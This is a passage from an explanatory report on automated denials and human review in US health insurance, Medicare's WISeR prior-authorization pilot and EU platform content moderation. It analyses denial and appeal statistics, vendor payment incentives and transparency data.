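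Appeals are much rarer in marketplace plans, and KFF's figures for these plans cover bills submitted after treatment. In 2024, the insurers that reported data through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19% of such claims. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about 0.3%. Insurers upheld 165,863 of the appealed denials, or 63%, although KFF gives the share as 66%. The known reversals make up about 0.1% of all denials, so the share that would be reversed if every denial were appealed could be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.8%, a range too wide to show how accurate the denials were.

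Marketplace insurers may win more appeals because many mistakes are corrected, and drop out of the data, before the appeal stage. For example, KFF's source does not count a denial if a doctor's office corrects a misspelt name and resubmits the claim, and the insurer then pays. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative and 36% were "other". State laws that require a physician to review denials based on medical necessity would not apply to most of these denials.

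In most of the Medicare, Medicaid and marketplace plans run by five large insurers, over a tenth of standard requests for prior authorization ended in denial in 2025, according to a Bloomberg analysis carried by the Los Angeles Times. Patients won about half of their appeals.

### What the figures leave out

The inspector general's and KFF's figures don't record whether software proposed a denial or how long anyone looked at it before confirming it, so they can't show that automation caused the errors or that a reviewer failed to catch them.

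UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth processed half of all skilled nursing requests, including many for other insurers. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided for themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. That figure covers only appealed denials, although LeadingAge concludes from it that naviHealth's algorithm or AI tools get decisions wrong "with this level of frequency". If patients appealed 18% of naviHealth's denials, which was the overall appeal rate, insurers reversed about 17% of its denials, or 2.4% of all the requests it handled.

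There are also reasons to doubt that the algorithm explains naviHealth's higher denial rates. The company denied 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% of those for long-term hospitals, 14 and 8 percentage points above the overall rates. In the Minnesota lawsuit, a UnitedHealth witness swore that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either. If she is right, something else explains the higher rates, such as naviHealth's instructions to staff or the mix of patients and insurers it serves. Both federal studies also cover only admissions, whereas much of the dispute over nH Predict is about when coverage of a stay should end. The studies therefore leave out the further requests a nursing facility has to send to keep a patient's care going, which LeadingAge says typically number two to four.

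The inspector general acknowledged that it could not tell from its data whether any denial was inappropriate. It asked CMS, which runs Medicare, to regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor that handled it, and to investigate the differences between insurers. It also asked CMS to fix whatever was going wrong in the first review of skilled nursing requests. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with any of these recommendations. The inspector general still lists the recommendations from the rehabilitation and long-term hospital study as open and expects an update on 7 December 2026.

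CMS has begun a pilot that collects more detailed data by plan and service, and expects to require such data from all plans in 2027. KFF expects the results to take several years to become available. Knowing the contractor and the service would make unusual denial rates much easier to find. To judge the review itself, CMS would also need to know whether software proposed the denial, whether the reviewer opened the medical record, and whether the appeal added new documents.

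Case files can answer some of these questions. In an audit of Health Share, a Medicaid organisation in Oregon, HHS OIG examined 100 denials and found that people without the appropriate expertise had made 13 of them. Appeal counts would not have revealed this, because someone without that expertise can still reach the right result. The inspector general plans an in-depth review of a sample of Medicare Advantage case files on post-acute care. If the office draws the sample at random from all denials, it can also estimate how many unappealed denials were wrong.

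Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that UnitedHealth audited how it develops its medical policies and found minor problems. The audit did not evaluate how the company applies those policies to patients.

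## Medicare's WISeR pilot, where a clinician must review every denial

Traditional Medicare has rarely made doctors ask for permission in advance. It received just under 400,000 prior authorization requests in fiscal year 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*. Since January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has been testing wider use of prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), is due to run until the end of 2031. CMS has assigned one technology company to each state. These companies use AI to help review requests, and CMS pays them a share of the money their denials save.

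According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot covers services that have been a source of fraud or overuse and can harm patients who don't need them. These services include knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, implanted nerve stimulators, epidural steroid injections for back pain and, in some states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The pilot excludes emergency care and services where a delay would put patients at substantial risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, counts 13 covered services. HealthDay (2026) gives 41, perhaps because it counts variants of a procedure separately.

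### The path of a request

A doctor in one of the six states can ask for approval before a procedure, or perform it and then send the bill. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes what happens in each case.

If she asks for approval first, the vendor should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. An approval is valid for 120 days. The vendor can also approve only some of the procedures in the request, or deny it, which CMS calls a "non-affirmation". If the request has a basic fault, such as an invalid patient number, the vendor dismisses it without considering medical need.

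After a denial, the doctor can correct the request and resubmit it as often as she likes. She can also ask to discuss it with a vendor clinician who specialises in the condition. But every resubmission goes back to the same vendor. To reach Medicare's ordinary appeal system, she has to perform the procedure and submit a claim, which Medicare's claims contractor will deny because of the earlier decision. So someone has to risk an unpaid bill before anyone outside the vendor reconsiders the case.

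If the doctor doesn't request prior authorization, the contractor suspends her claim and the vendor requests the medical records. She has 45 days to send them. If nothing arrives, the contractor denies the claim by default. The guide is unclear about whether the vendor is paid for such a denial.

### What CMS requires of the clinician

Software may approve requests by itself, and CMS wants automatic approvals wherever possible. For denials, CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a medical review by an appropriately licensed clinician. CMS adds in its FAQ that the clinician must have relevant expertise, and that any recommendation to deny will come from a clinician and "not a machine".

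The guide describes a smaller role for clinicians. Before issuing a denial, the vendor must "coordinate with" its clinicians to conduct a medical review and confirm that the request fails Medicare's criteria. If a clinician only confirms a failure that software has already found, she is approving a proposed denial. The guide sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't specify whether the clinician may see the software's assessment before forming her own.

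It also allows vendors to deny requests for technical errors or insufficient documentation. A clinician could review such a request carefully, correctly find that a required note is missing, and still deny a patient who qualifies for the treatment.

Cohere Health, the vendor for Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Insurers say the same of their own tools, but software can still influence clinicians by sending them only the requests it didn't approve.

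### How the vendors earn their money

For each denial that stands, the guide's formula for prior authorization gives the vendor

B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q.

B is the average amount Medicare spends in that region on a visit that includes the procedure, excluding the patient's share. The discount, d, is the share of claims for the procedure in that state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It removes savings that Medicare would probably have made without the pilot. The quality multiplier, q, is 1 for a vendor that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 0.95 for 60% to 84%, and 0.90 for anything lower.

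If B is $1,000 and the discount is 10%, the vendor earns $225 for a denial with a high quality score, $202.50 for a denial with the lowest score, and nothing for an approval.

Sources disagree about the vendors' share of the savings. EFF wrote that vendors could receive "as much as 20 percent", and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* repeats that figure from EFF's complaint, but the guide gives 25%. The vendors' signed agreements override the guide if the two conflict, but CMS revised the guide in December 2025 to match an amendment to those agreements, so the contractual rate is probably 25% too. A vendor could still receive about 20% after the adjustments, for example if it had the lowest quality score and worked in a state with an 11% discount.

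CMS argues that its rules discourage wrong denials. A vendor earns nothing from a denial if it approves the request on a resubmission within 120 days or if a later appeal succeeds, and CMS takes back any payment it has already made. The vendor also pays to process every resubmission.

These rules work only if enough wrong denials are followed by a reversal. Let p be the share of wrong denials that someone reverses and c the vendor's cost of handling each reversal. In the example, a wrong denial earns the vendor an average of

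(1 − p) × $225 − p × c.

If c is $50, wrong denials remain profitable until about 82% of them are reversed. Most reversals have to come from the vendor, which gives up $225 each time it approves a resubmission. Medicare's appeal bodies don't lose money when they reverse a denial, but they may review few cases. In 2022, before the pilot, doctors and patients appealed 6.4% of prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare, according to KFF.

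CMS also audits the vendors' decisions, and the results count towards their quality scores. EFF objects that a low score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%. A vendor that fell from the top band to the bottom would still earn more than before if it increased the number of denials it is paid for by over 11%. But CMS can also demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove the vendor from the pilot. A vendor that hopes to stay until 2031 has much more to lose from removal than from a low score, if it believes CMS would remove it.

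Exemptions create a further conflict of interest. National Law Review reported that doctors who submit at least ten requests and have 90% of them approved can skip the reviews, starting in Washington on 6 July 2026. Vendors can no longer be paid for denying an exempt doctor's requests, and two denials in ten requests are enough to prevent an exemption. Vendors may lower the 90% threshold but can't raise it.

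### What CMS wrote to the vendors

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 under the freedom of information law and has since received about 1,800 pages, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. EFF says they include the vendors' agreements, status reports and estimates of the pilot's impact by CMS's Office of the Actuary. They also include letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, which Newsweek produced with the help of an AI assistant, quotes from these letters.

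| Vendor | Problem CMS raised | Vendor's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems that "did not affect the clinical review process" |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
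| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the release |

Only the letter to Virtix casts doubt on the denials themselves. The other three are about delays and technical failures, which a new programme might overcome. Zyter's clinicians may well have reviewed their cases properly while the decision letters failed to go out. But a doctor can't correct a request if she hasn't heard that the vendor denied it, or if the letter she receives is blank. Such failures weaken unlimited resubmission, one of the protections CMS relies on.

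In response to its findings, CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment, according to Hanson. EFF reports that CMS required a corrective plan from Virtix.

### Denial rates and waiting times

Two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, which cites the status reports. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that vendors approved only 62% of requests on the doctor's first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

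According to Crowell & Moring, EFF's complaint contrasts the Texas rate with approvals of about 92% in Medicare Advantage, but this comparison is weak because private plans require prior authorization for a much wider range of services, many of them routine. The contractors that normally handle traditional Medicare's claims are a better comparison. Hanson writes that Medicare pays them for the cost of their reviews, so they don't gain from a denial. Yet 28.8% of reviews in traditional Medicare ended in denial in 2023. In Texas, 38% of requests failed at first, but the higher rate could come from the choice of services or from doctors' unfamiliarity with the new paperwork. Virtix's rate of more than half is harder to explain that way.

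Crowell & Moring also gives a figure of 84% for Texas, which it connects with human review, but it does not explain clearly what the figure measures. If 84% is the share of requests that vendors eventually approved, they reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals. That would suggest that many of the patients initially refused did qualify, whether the fault lay with the reviewer or with the doctor's paperwork.

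A high approval rate can be equally uninformative about the quality of reviews. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

Doctors in Ohio still reported long waits. EFF published responses to a March 2026 feedback form in which one doctor described patients crying in pain while their procedures were on hold. One request in a status report had gone unanswered for 83 days. In Washington, 16 hospitals told their state association in April that procedures that used to take two weeks to complete now took four to eight. Senator Cantwell's office published that survey along with the case of Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman with scoliosis. Medicare had previously covered his epidural steroid injections without significant delay, but the pilot denied him one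 on 4 March.

Chris McMullen, a spine specialist at the University of Washington, spoke of "blanket denials", Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. People who fill in feedback forms or speak at news conferences are more likely to have had a bad experience, so we can't tell from their accounts how common these problems were. The hospital survey is somewhat better evidence on waiting times, although hospitals also have a financial interest in the procedures.

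### Fewer procedures

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University studied the pilot's effect in a research letter published in JAMA in October 2026, using a database of more than 310 million patient records. According to HealthDay, they compared the six pilot states with all the other states and the District of Columbia, before the pilot began (2024 and 2025) and after (January to June 2026).

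This method, called difference-in-differences, separates the pilot's effect from a national trend. Suppose each of the six states averaged 730 injections a month before the launch and 600 afterwards, while the average in the other states fell from 500 to 480. The estimated effect is the additional drop in the six states, 130 − 20 = 110 injections a month. The study's actual estimates were 109.6 fewer monthly encounters (15.0%) for epidural steroid injections and 56.3 fewer (19.5%) for the other services.

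The estimate assumes that without the pilot, the six states would have followed the same trend as the rest of the country. Neprash and Barnett tested this assumption with procedures that Medicare had planned to include but never did. Those procedures showed no real drop, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, which makes it much more likely that the new requirement caused the decline. CMS may be able to make a closer comparison later because it chose states comparable to others in the same claims region, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

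The study can't show whether the patients needed the missing procedures. Its data show one fewer encounter whether a vendor rightly denied a useless injection or a doctor never requested a necessary one because of the paperwork. Neprash said this was the key question that the researchers couldn't yet answer. If most of the missing procedures were unnecessary, patients benefited by avoiding the risk of pain, bleeding and infection, which CMS says such procedures can cause.

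Money Talks News reports that the drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the drop in other services went only from 21% to 18%. Vendors may have cleared their backlogs, or doctors may have learned what to send. Some injections may also have been postponed from the first quarter to the second. At the study's implied baseline of about 730 a month, a state would have had roughly 460 fewer injections than expected in the first quarter. If 100 of those took place in the second quarter instead, the second-quarter drop would have been about 14% without them. Patients whose injections were postponed still received them, but they may have spent the intervening weeks in pain.

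### Whether the clinicians catch errors

Neither EFF's account of the records nor Hanson's gives the time clinicians spend on a case, how often they override the software, or how many wrong denials they catch. Unlike the Cigna doctors' monthly totals, the number of denials is low enough that clinicians could have reviewed each one carefully, but they could also have signed each in seconds. At five minutes each, 20,000 denials would take about 1,670 hours, which is three months of full-time work for three or four clinicians split between two companies. At twenty minutes each, the same work would take about fourteen clinicians.

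CMS is in a better position to find out than most regulators. It could ask each vendor how many requests the software passed to a clinician and what share of them the clinician approved. If the software only approves requests or passes them on, that share is the closest available equivalent of an override rate. CMS already audits decisions, so it could also estimate the detection rate through a blind second review of a random sample of these requests, including those the clinician approved. In June 2026, Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data on the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

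TechTarget reports that EFF considers a human in the loop "probably not enough", because the protection depends on whether the clinician has time to evaluate the request and authority to overrule the software. CMS's published rules give clinicians some authority, since a denial can't go out without a clinician's review. The rules do much less to ensure that clinicians have enough time, or to protect those whose approvals cost their employer money.

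### The dispute in Congress

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. Hanson quotes its conclusion that the launch document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims from the government to the companies. The conclusion does not address whether people or software make the decisions at the companies.

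The 12 May ruling gave lawmakers 60 days to force votes on repeal (Becker's Hospital Review, *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The Senate rejected the attempt along party lines in July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Hanson gives the vote as 46 to 50.

The pilot has opponents in both parties. On 9 June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment that would bar CMS from spending federal money on WISeR or similar programmes in traditional Medicare, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). The spending bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the pilot running.

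A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services CMS might add to the pilot. Delays in approving these could be far more dangerous than a delayed injection for back pain. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that runs the pilot, said in June 2026 that CMS was not considering changes to the pilot's list of services, according to Money Talks News.

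The stopgap law expires on 11 December 2026. If the next spending law includes the House committee's ban, CMS will have to stop the pilot. If it doesn't, opponents can try again after 3 January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, though a repeal would still need the president's signature.

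## Content removal: platform data, appeals and outside review

WISeR's vendors must have a clinician review a request before denying it, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a social media platform to involve its staff only if the user complains about a removal. The first person to see many removed posts is therefore whoever handles the complaint.

### From one image to a suspended account

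Platforms remove posts that a classifier rates as near-certain violations, and they also remove copies of images they have already banned. Matching software finds these copies by calculating a short code, or hash, from each new image and comparing it with the hashes of banned images.

Meta calls its collections of banned images Media Matching Service banks. It also takes part in a hash database that companies share through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. The US digital rights group CDT (2022) noted that Meta had published little about its banks and that it was unclear whether they included the shared hashes. If they do, one wrong entry could lead several companies to remove a harmless image.

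A removal can also add a "strike" to the user's account, and a platform may suspend an account that collects too many. Suppose a platform suspends accounts after five strikes and wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts. If the errors were independent, the chance of wrongly removing five particular harmless posts would be one in ten billion. But a user who shares one wrongly banned image in five groups could get all five strikes from a single mistake.

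### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that resembled the crest of the National Police and depicted police violence. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to a matching bank, so its software removed the post. The user took the case to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its decisions. According to the Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), 215 people appealed removals of the image and 98% won. Meta nevertheless left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

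Each successful appeal restored one post, but the software kept removing other copies. The Board called the result a "mass and disproportionate removal", as quoted in Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board*. If 5% of affected users appealed, Meta removed about 4,300 copies, and more than 4,000 stayed down.

Meta already had the information it needed to find the mistake. If it had checked the bank entry after the first ten appeals, it could have prevented 205 of the 215 appealed removals (95%). Meta says in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was starting to test a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the causes of wrong removals. The Oversight Board wanted a deadline for Meta to delete a wrong entry after flagging it for another review.

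A check that depends on appeals works best for images that many people share. If only twenty people post a wrongly banned image and 5% of them appeal, Meta receives one appeal and might treat it as an isolated case.

### Breast cancer posts

A classifier can repeat the same kind of mistake even when there is no bank entry to correct. In one of the Board's first cases, a Brazilian user posted eight images on Instagram for "Pink October", a breast cancer awareness campaign. Several showed breasts and nipples to illustrate symptoms. Meta's rules allowed nudity for this purpose, but its automated systems removed the post, as the company confirms in *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*.

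After the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta restored the post and asked the Board to drop the case, but the Board refused. Engadget's *Facebook's oversight board's first judgments overturn four moderation decisions* quotes the Board's concern about a "lack of proper human oversight". The Board recommended that Meta tell users when software has moderated their posts, let them appeal to a person in certain cases, and get better at detecting text within images. Better text detection would help because words such as "breast cancer" can show that an exception applies even when the picture looks like ordinary nudity.

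The problem persisted in 2025. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) concerns fifteen more posts, including drawings of symptoms and photographs of mastectomy scars. Meta removed them after an "initial review" and accepted that this was wrong once the Board raised the cases. Fifteen chosen cases can't show how often such mistakes happen. But Meta's quick agreement in both 2020 and 2025 suggests that these judgements were not difficult, and that an attentive reviewer who knew the exception could have made them correctly the first time.

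The Oversight Board also asked Meta to keep auditing a statistically representative sample of its automated removals, and repeated the recommendation in a later case about breast self-examination. Such an audit would include posts whose owners never appealed.

### How much removal is automatic

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* is the largest public record of content moderation. Platforms must submit a "statement of reasons" for each restriction and disclose whether they used automated means. In the six months to early September 2026, 367 platforms submitted about 3.8 billion statements and marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

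The 43% reflects online shops more than social media. Kieran Maynard's *DSA statements of reasons*, a personal blog post, reports that Google Shopping submits the large majority of statements, almost all of them about product listings. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted about 630 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the second half of 2025, which would be about a sixth of the later six-month total.

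The social media platforms' answers about automation differ enormously:

- TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated.
- Pinterest marked 99% as partly automated, with people finding the content.
- Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated.
- X marked nearly all as made without automation.

These differences probably reflect how platforms fill in the form more than how they moderate. Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest all reported extensive full automation in the separate transparency reports that the DSA requires. X's statements show that it made nearly all its decisions on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible without any automation. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes the same contradiction in Meta's data from before the EU standardised the reports.

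One reason may be that the categories are unclear. Suppose a moderator bans an image and software then removes 999 copies. One platform might mark all 1,000 removals as partly automated because a person judged the image. Another might mark 999 as fully automated because nobody looked at those posts. Both labels are defensible, but the second is more useful to someone whose post was an innocent copy. Trujillo and colleagues ask the Commission to define the categories more explicitly.

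The number of removals can depend on which record one uses. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative, under their own rules, in the second half of 2025, and its two columns should match.

| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
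| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |

The database's counts for Facebook and Instagram agree quite well with the platforms' own reports, so the data can be used to estimate the number of actions, although the two platforms' automation labels are not usable. The database leaves out most of the actions that YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn report.

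The table shows that it is not easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms, although the Commission wrote in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that its new template had made it so. The template did make the mismatches easier to find, which was another of its purposes. The Commission discussed these mismatches with the platforms in December 2026, at a meeting described in *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. The participants promised to publish the most accurate data possible.

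### How accurate the platforms say they are

The transparency reports must also include accuracy figures for automated moderation, such as precision and recall. Precision is the share of posts flagged by software that break the rules, so low precision means many wrongly flagged posts. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software finds.

Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. If the 96% applied to all 171.8 million actions in its report, about 6.9 million would have been wrong in six months in the EU alone. YouTube reported a precision of 86% for videos and other user content, and a recall of 0.15%, which, taken literally, means its software missed almost every violation.

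YouTube still reported an overall accuracy of 98.9%. This is possible because most content breaks no rules. If 100 of 10,000 videos are violations, software that finds none of them is right about the other 9,900 and has an accuracy of 99%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how a platform treats the people whose posts it removes.

Precision would be a good measure of wrong removals if the platform calculated it by having people re-examine a random sample of removals. If the platform instead counted a removal as wrong only after a successful appeal, every unchallenged mistake would count as correct. The Colombian cartoon would then have counted as about 211 errors, however many copies the software had removed.

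The law also requires these figures for each official EU language. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country, and Pinterest reported by neither language nor country. A figure for Romania combines posts in Romanian and Hungarian, so it could hide poor performance in Hungarian, which fewer people there speak.

### Appeals to the platform itself

Users have challenged 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the DSA took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. tportal's *Dvije godine DSA-a* attributes these figures to the European Commission. The reversal rate covers only the decisions people challenged, and people with a good case are probably more likely to complain. El Español's *La DSA obliga a las 'big tech' a revertir casi 50 millones* (2026) applies the rate more broadly,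 taking it to mean that about one in three moderation decisions did not survive review.

The 30% also combines appeals from users who wanted a post or account restored with appeals from users who had reported a post that the platform left up. A reversal also does not prove that a person reviewed the case, since a second program could have overruled the first.

Some appeals get no review. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a sexualised AI image of an Indian woman on Instagram. A user reported it as pornography, and Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without review. The user appealed, and the system automatically closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Oversight Board selected the case. *Sudan’s Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* (2024) describes another appeal, over a video users had reported,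 that Meta closed without review.

These reports were denied by default because nobody reviewed them in time. Such denials also make reversal rates harder to interpret. Suppose users file 100 appeals, software closes 40 unread, and reviewers reverse 30 of the other 60. The reversal rate is 30% across all appeals, but reviewers reversed half of the decisions they saw. The EU reports now have a separate category for appeals that never led to a decision, such as withdrawn ones. That category would be more useful if platforms stated how many appeals they closed because time ran out.

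In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or send evidence. When a post seems to break the rules only if read out of context, this removes the user's best chance of correcting the software's decision. Meta has now promised to let users add an explanation in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. It will also cut the clicks needed to report illegal content from between 11 and 20 to two.

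The Commission made Meta's commitments binding on 30 November 2026 and gave the company four months to carry them out, as announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. It also closed two parts of its investigation, but others continue, including those on deceptive advertisements and disinformation. Under the commitments, users will be able to send an explanation and files with an appeal. This will improve review only if whoever decides the appeal reads the explanation and has time to open the files.

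### Independent review in the EU

A user who loses an internal appeal can go to an out-of-court dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent. Hughes (2026) writes in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that nine such bodies work together in a network. He runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, which is based in Dublin and is free for users. Platforms must deal with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

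The Appeals Centre asks the platform for the disputed post and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own rules. Its method resembles the expert re-examination described earlier, except that the cases come from people who complained. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives results for April 2025 to March 2026:

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overruled |
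|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspension of an account | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |
| A reported post left up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

The Appeals Centre's headline rate of 59% mostly reflects posts that platforms left up, because these made up almost three-quarters of the cases it reviewed. Campaign groups also sent it many examples of hate speech. The 52% rate is the better measure of wrongful removal. That rate was highest for posts about restricted goods and services, at 65 of 100 reviewed cases, and was 48% for nudity and sexual activity.

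In one nudity case, Facebook removed an artistic photograph by a Czech photographer, even though the photographer had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules require. The photographer complained in December 2025. The Appeals Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. The age restriction was more precise than removal, but the photographer waited about three months for it.

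The Appeals Centre disagreed with 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed, while Facebook's reported precision implies that only 4% of what its software flags is wrong. Under the earlier formula for appealed denials, these figures can both be correct if a wrong removal is about 29 times as likely as a correct one to be reviewed. A ratio that high is somewhat plausible because spammers and people who run fake accounts have little reason to appeal to an outside body. The comparison is rough because moderators, rather than software, may have made some of the disputed removals.

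### Cases the platform did not defend

If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Appeals Centre can decide in the user's favour by default. It did this in 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions, or 72%. Users won 88% of the time only if these defaults count as wins, and nobody outside the platform had seen the content in those cases.

The error rate is very uncertain because the Appeals Centre could not review removals that platforms did not defend. It decided nearly 1,800 disputes over removed posts and overruled the platform in about 306 of those it could review. Platforms were wrong in 17% of the 1,800 if all the undefended removals were correct, and in 84% if they were all wrong. For the roughly 5,000 suspended accounts, the same calculation gives a range of about 1% to 98%.

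Suspensions became the most common type of dispute soon after the Appeals Centre began accepting them in June 2025, and the Centre had received more than 14,000 requests by March 2026. Suspended users can lose contacts, photographs or income along with the account. Meta promises that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. These cases could have tested whether its human reviewers catch errors, but Meta sent the Centre content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes.

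Platforms sometimes told the Appeals Centre that they couldn't find the content, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile. Even when platforms cooperate, the Appeals Centre asks only for the last post that led to the suspension. If an account had five strikes, a reviewer who sees only the fifth post can't tell whether the first four strikes were fair.

In October 2025, YouTube gave a different reason for having sent nothing in most of 343 eligible disputes. It said the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The concern was reasonable because a removed video may contain personal information about other people. The two sides later signed a data-sharing agreement, so privacy is a weaker explanation for what followed. From October 2025 to September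 2026, the Appeals Centre asked Google, YouTube's owner, for more than 850 items and received two, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

Michigan treated a claimant's silence as proof of fraud and could then take the money. The Appeals Centre also rules against the side that stays silent, but platforms can ignore its rulings, so they lose little by not responding. Platforms don't reliably follow reasoned decisions either. The Appeals Centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions on hate speech cases from three campaign groups and learned of only a handful that they had carried out.

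In the year to September 2026, the Appeals Centre received 43,000 disputes and overruled platforms in 74% of the cases it could review. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) puts the number of reviewed cases at nearly 5,000. Reported scams that platforms had left up account for a little of the increase from an earlier 59%. If about 1,000 of these cases were scam cases with a rate of 86%, the rate for the rest was still about 71%.

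The increase doesn't show that platforms' decisions got worse. Users may have brought stronger cases, or platforms may have sent the Appeals Centre content for a different mix of disputes. Users can now let the platform reverse its decision when the Centre first contacts it, which should lower the rate by removing some clear mistakes from the figures.

### Volume, speed and the people who review

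Platforms have good reasons to automate much of this work. Facebook and Instagram reported about 228 million actions on their own initiative in the EU in six months. If a person spent 30 seconds confirming each one, the work would take 1.9 million hours, which is about 2,100 people working full-time for those six months. That is a large team, but a possible one for a company of Meta's size. Reviewing everything the software flags as suspicious would take far more people, and many decisions take longer than 30 seconds and require someone who knows the language.

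Much of that work would also achieve little. More than three-quarters of Meta's statements in the EU database concern accounts, and many of those accounts are probably fake. A person who checked the removal of a million obvious spam accounts would rarely find a mistake.

Speed is a stronger argument for automation. If a video of an attack gets 10,000 views an hour and waits six hours for a moderator, 60,000 people may see it first. Trujillo and colleagues cite research by Truong and others that found that delays in taking down illegal content make moderation ineffective. Human review also requires moderators to look at violence and sexual abuse that software could remove without showing it to anyone.

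A platform can meet both concerns by removing the most dangerous posts at once and having a person check the doubtful ones soon afterwards. A post removed by mistake is then unavailable for a few hours instead of permanently. This works well for a holiday photograph but less well for a report from a protest, which may be of little interest by the next day. The platform must also start the check itself, since most users may never appeal.

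Meta's plan for "AI-first enforcement" could improve on both its older software and its moderators, if its early results with sexual solicitation extend to other kinds of content. Newer models may also be better at reading text in an image, which the breast cancer posts required. But outsiders can't check this from the EU database, because Meta marks none of its decisions there as fully automated, or from suspension disputes, because Meta rarely sends reviewers the content.

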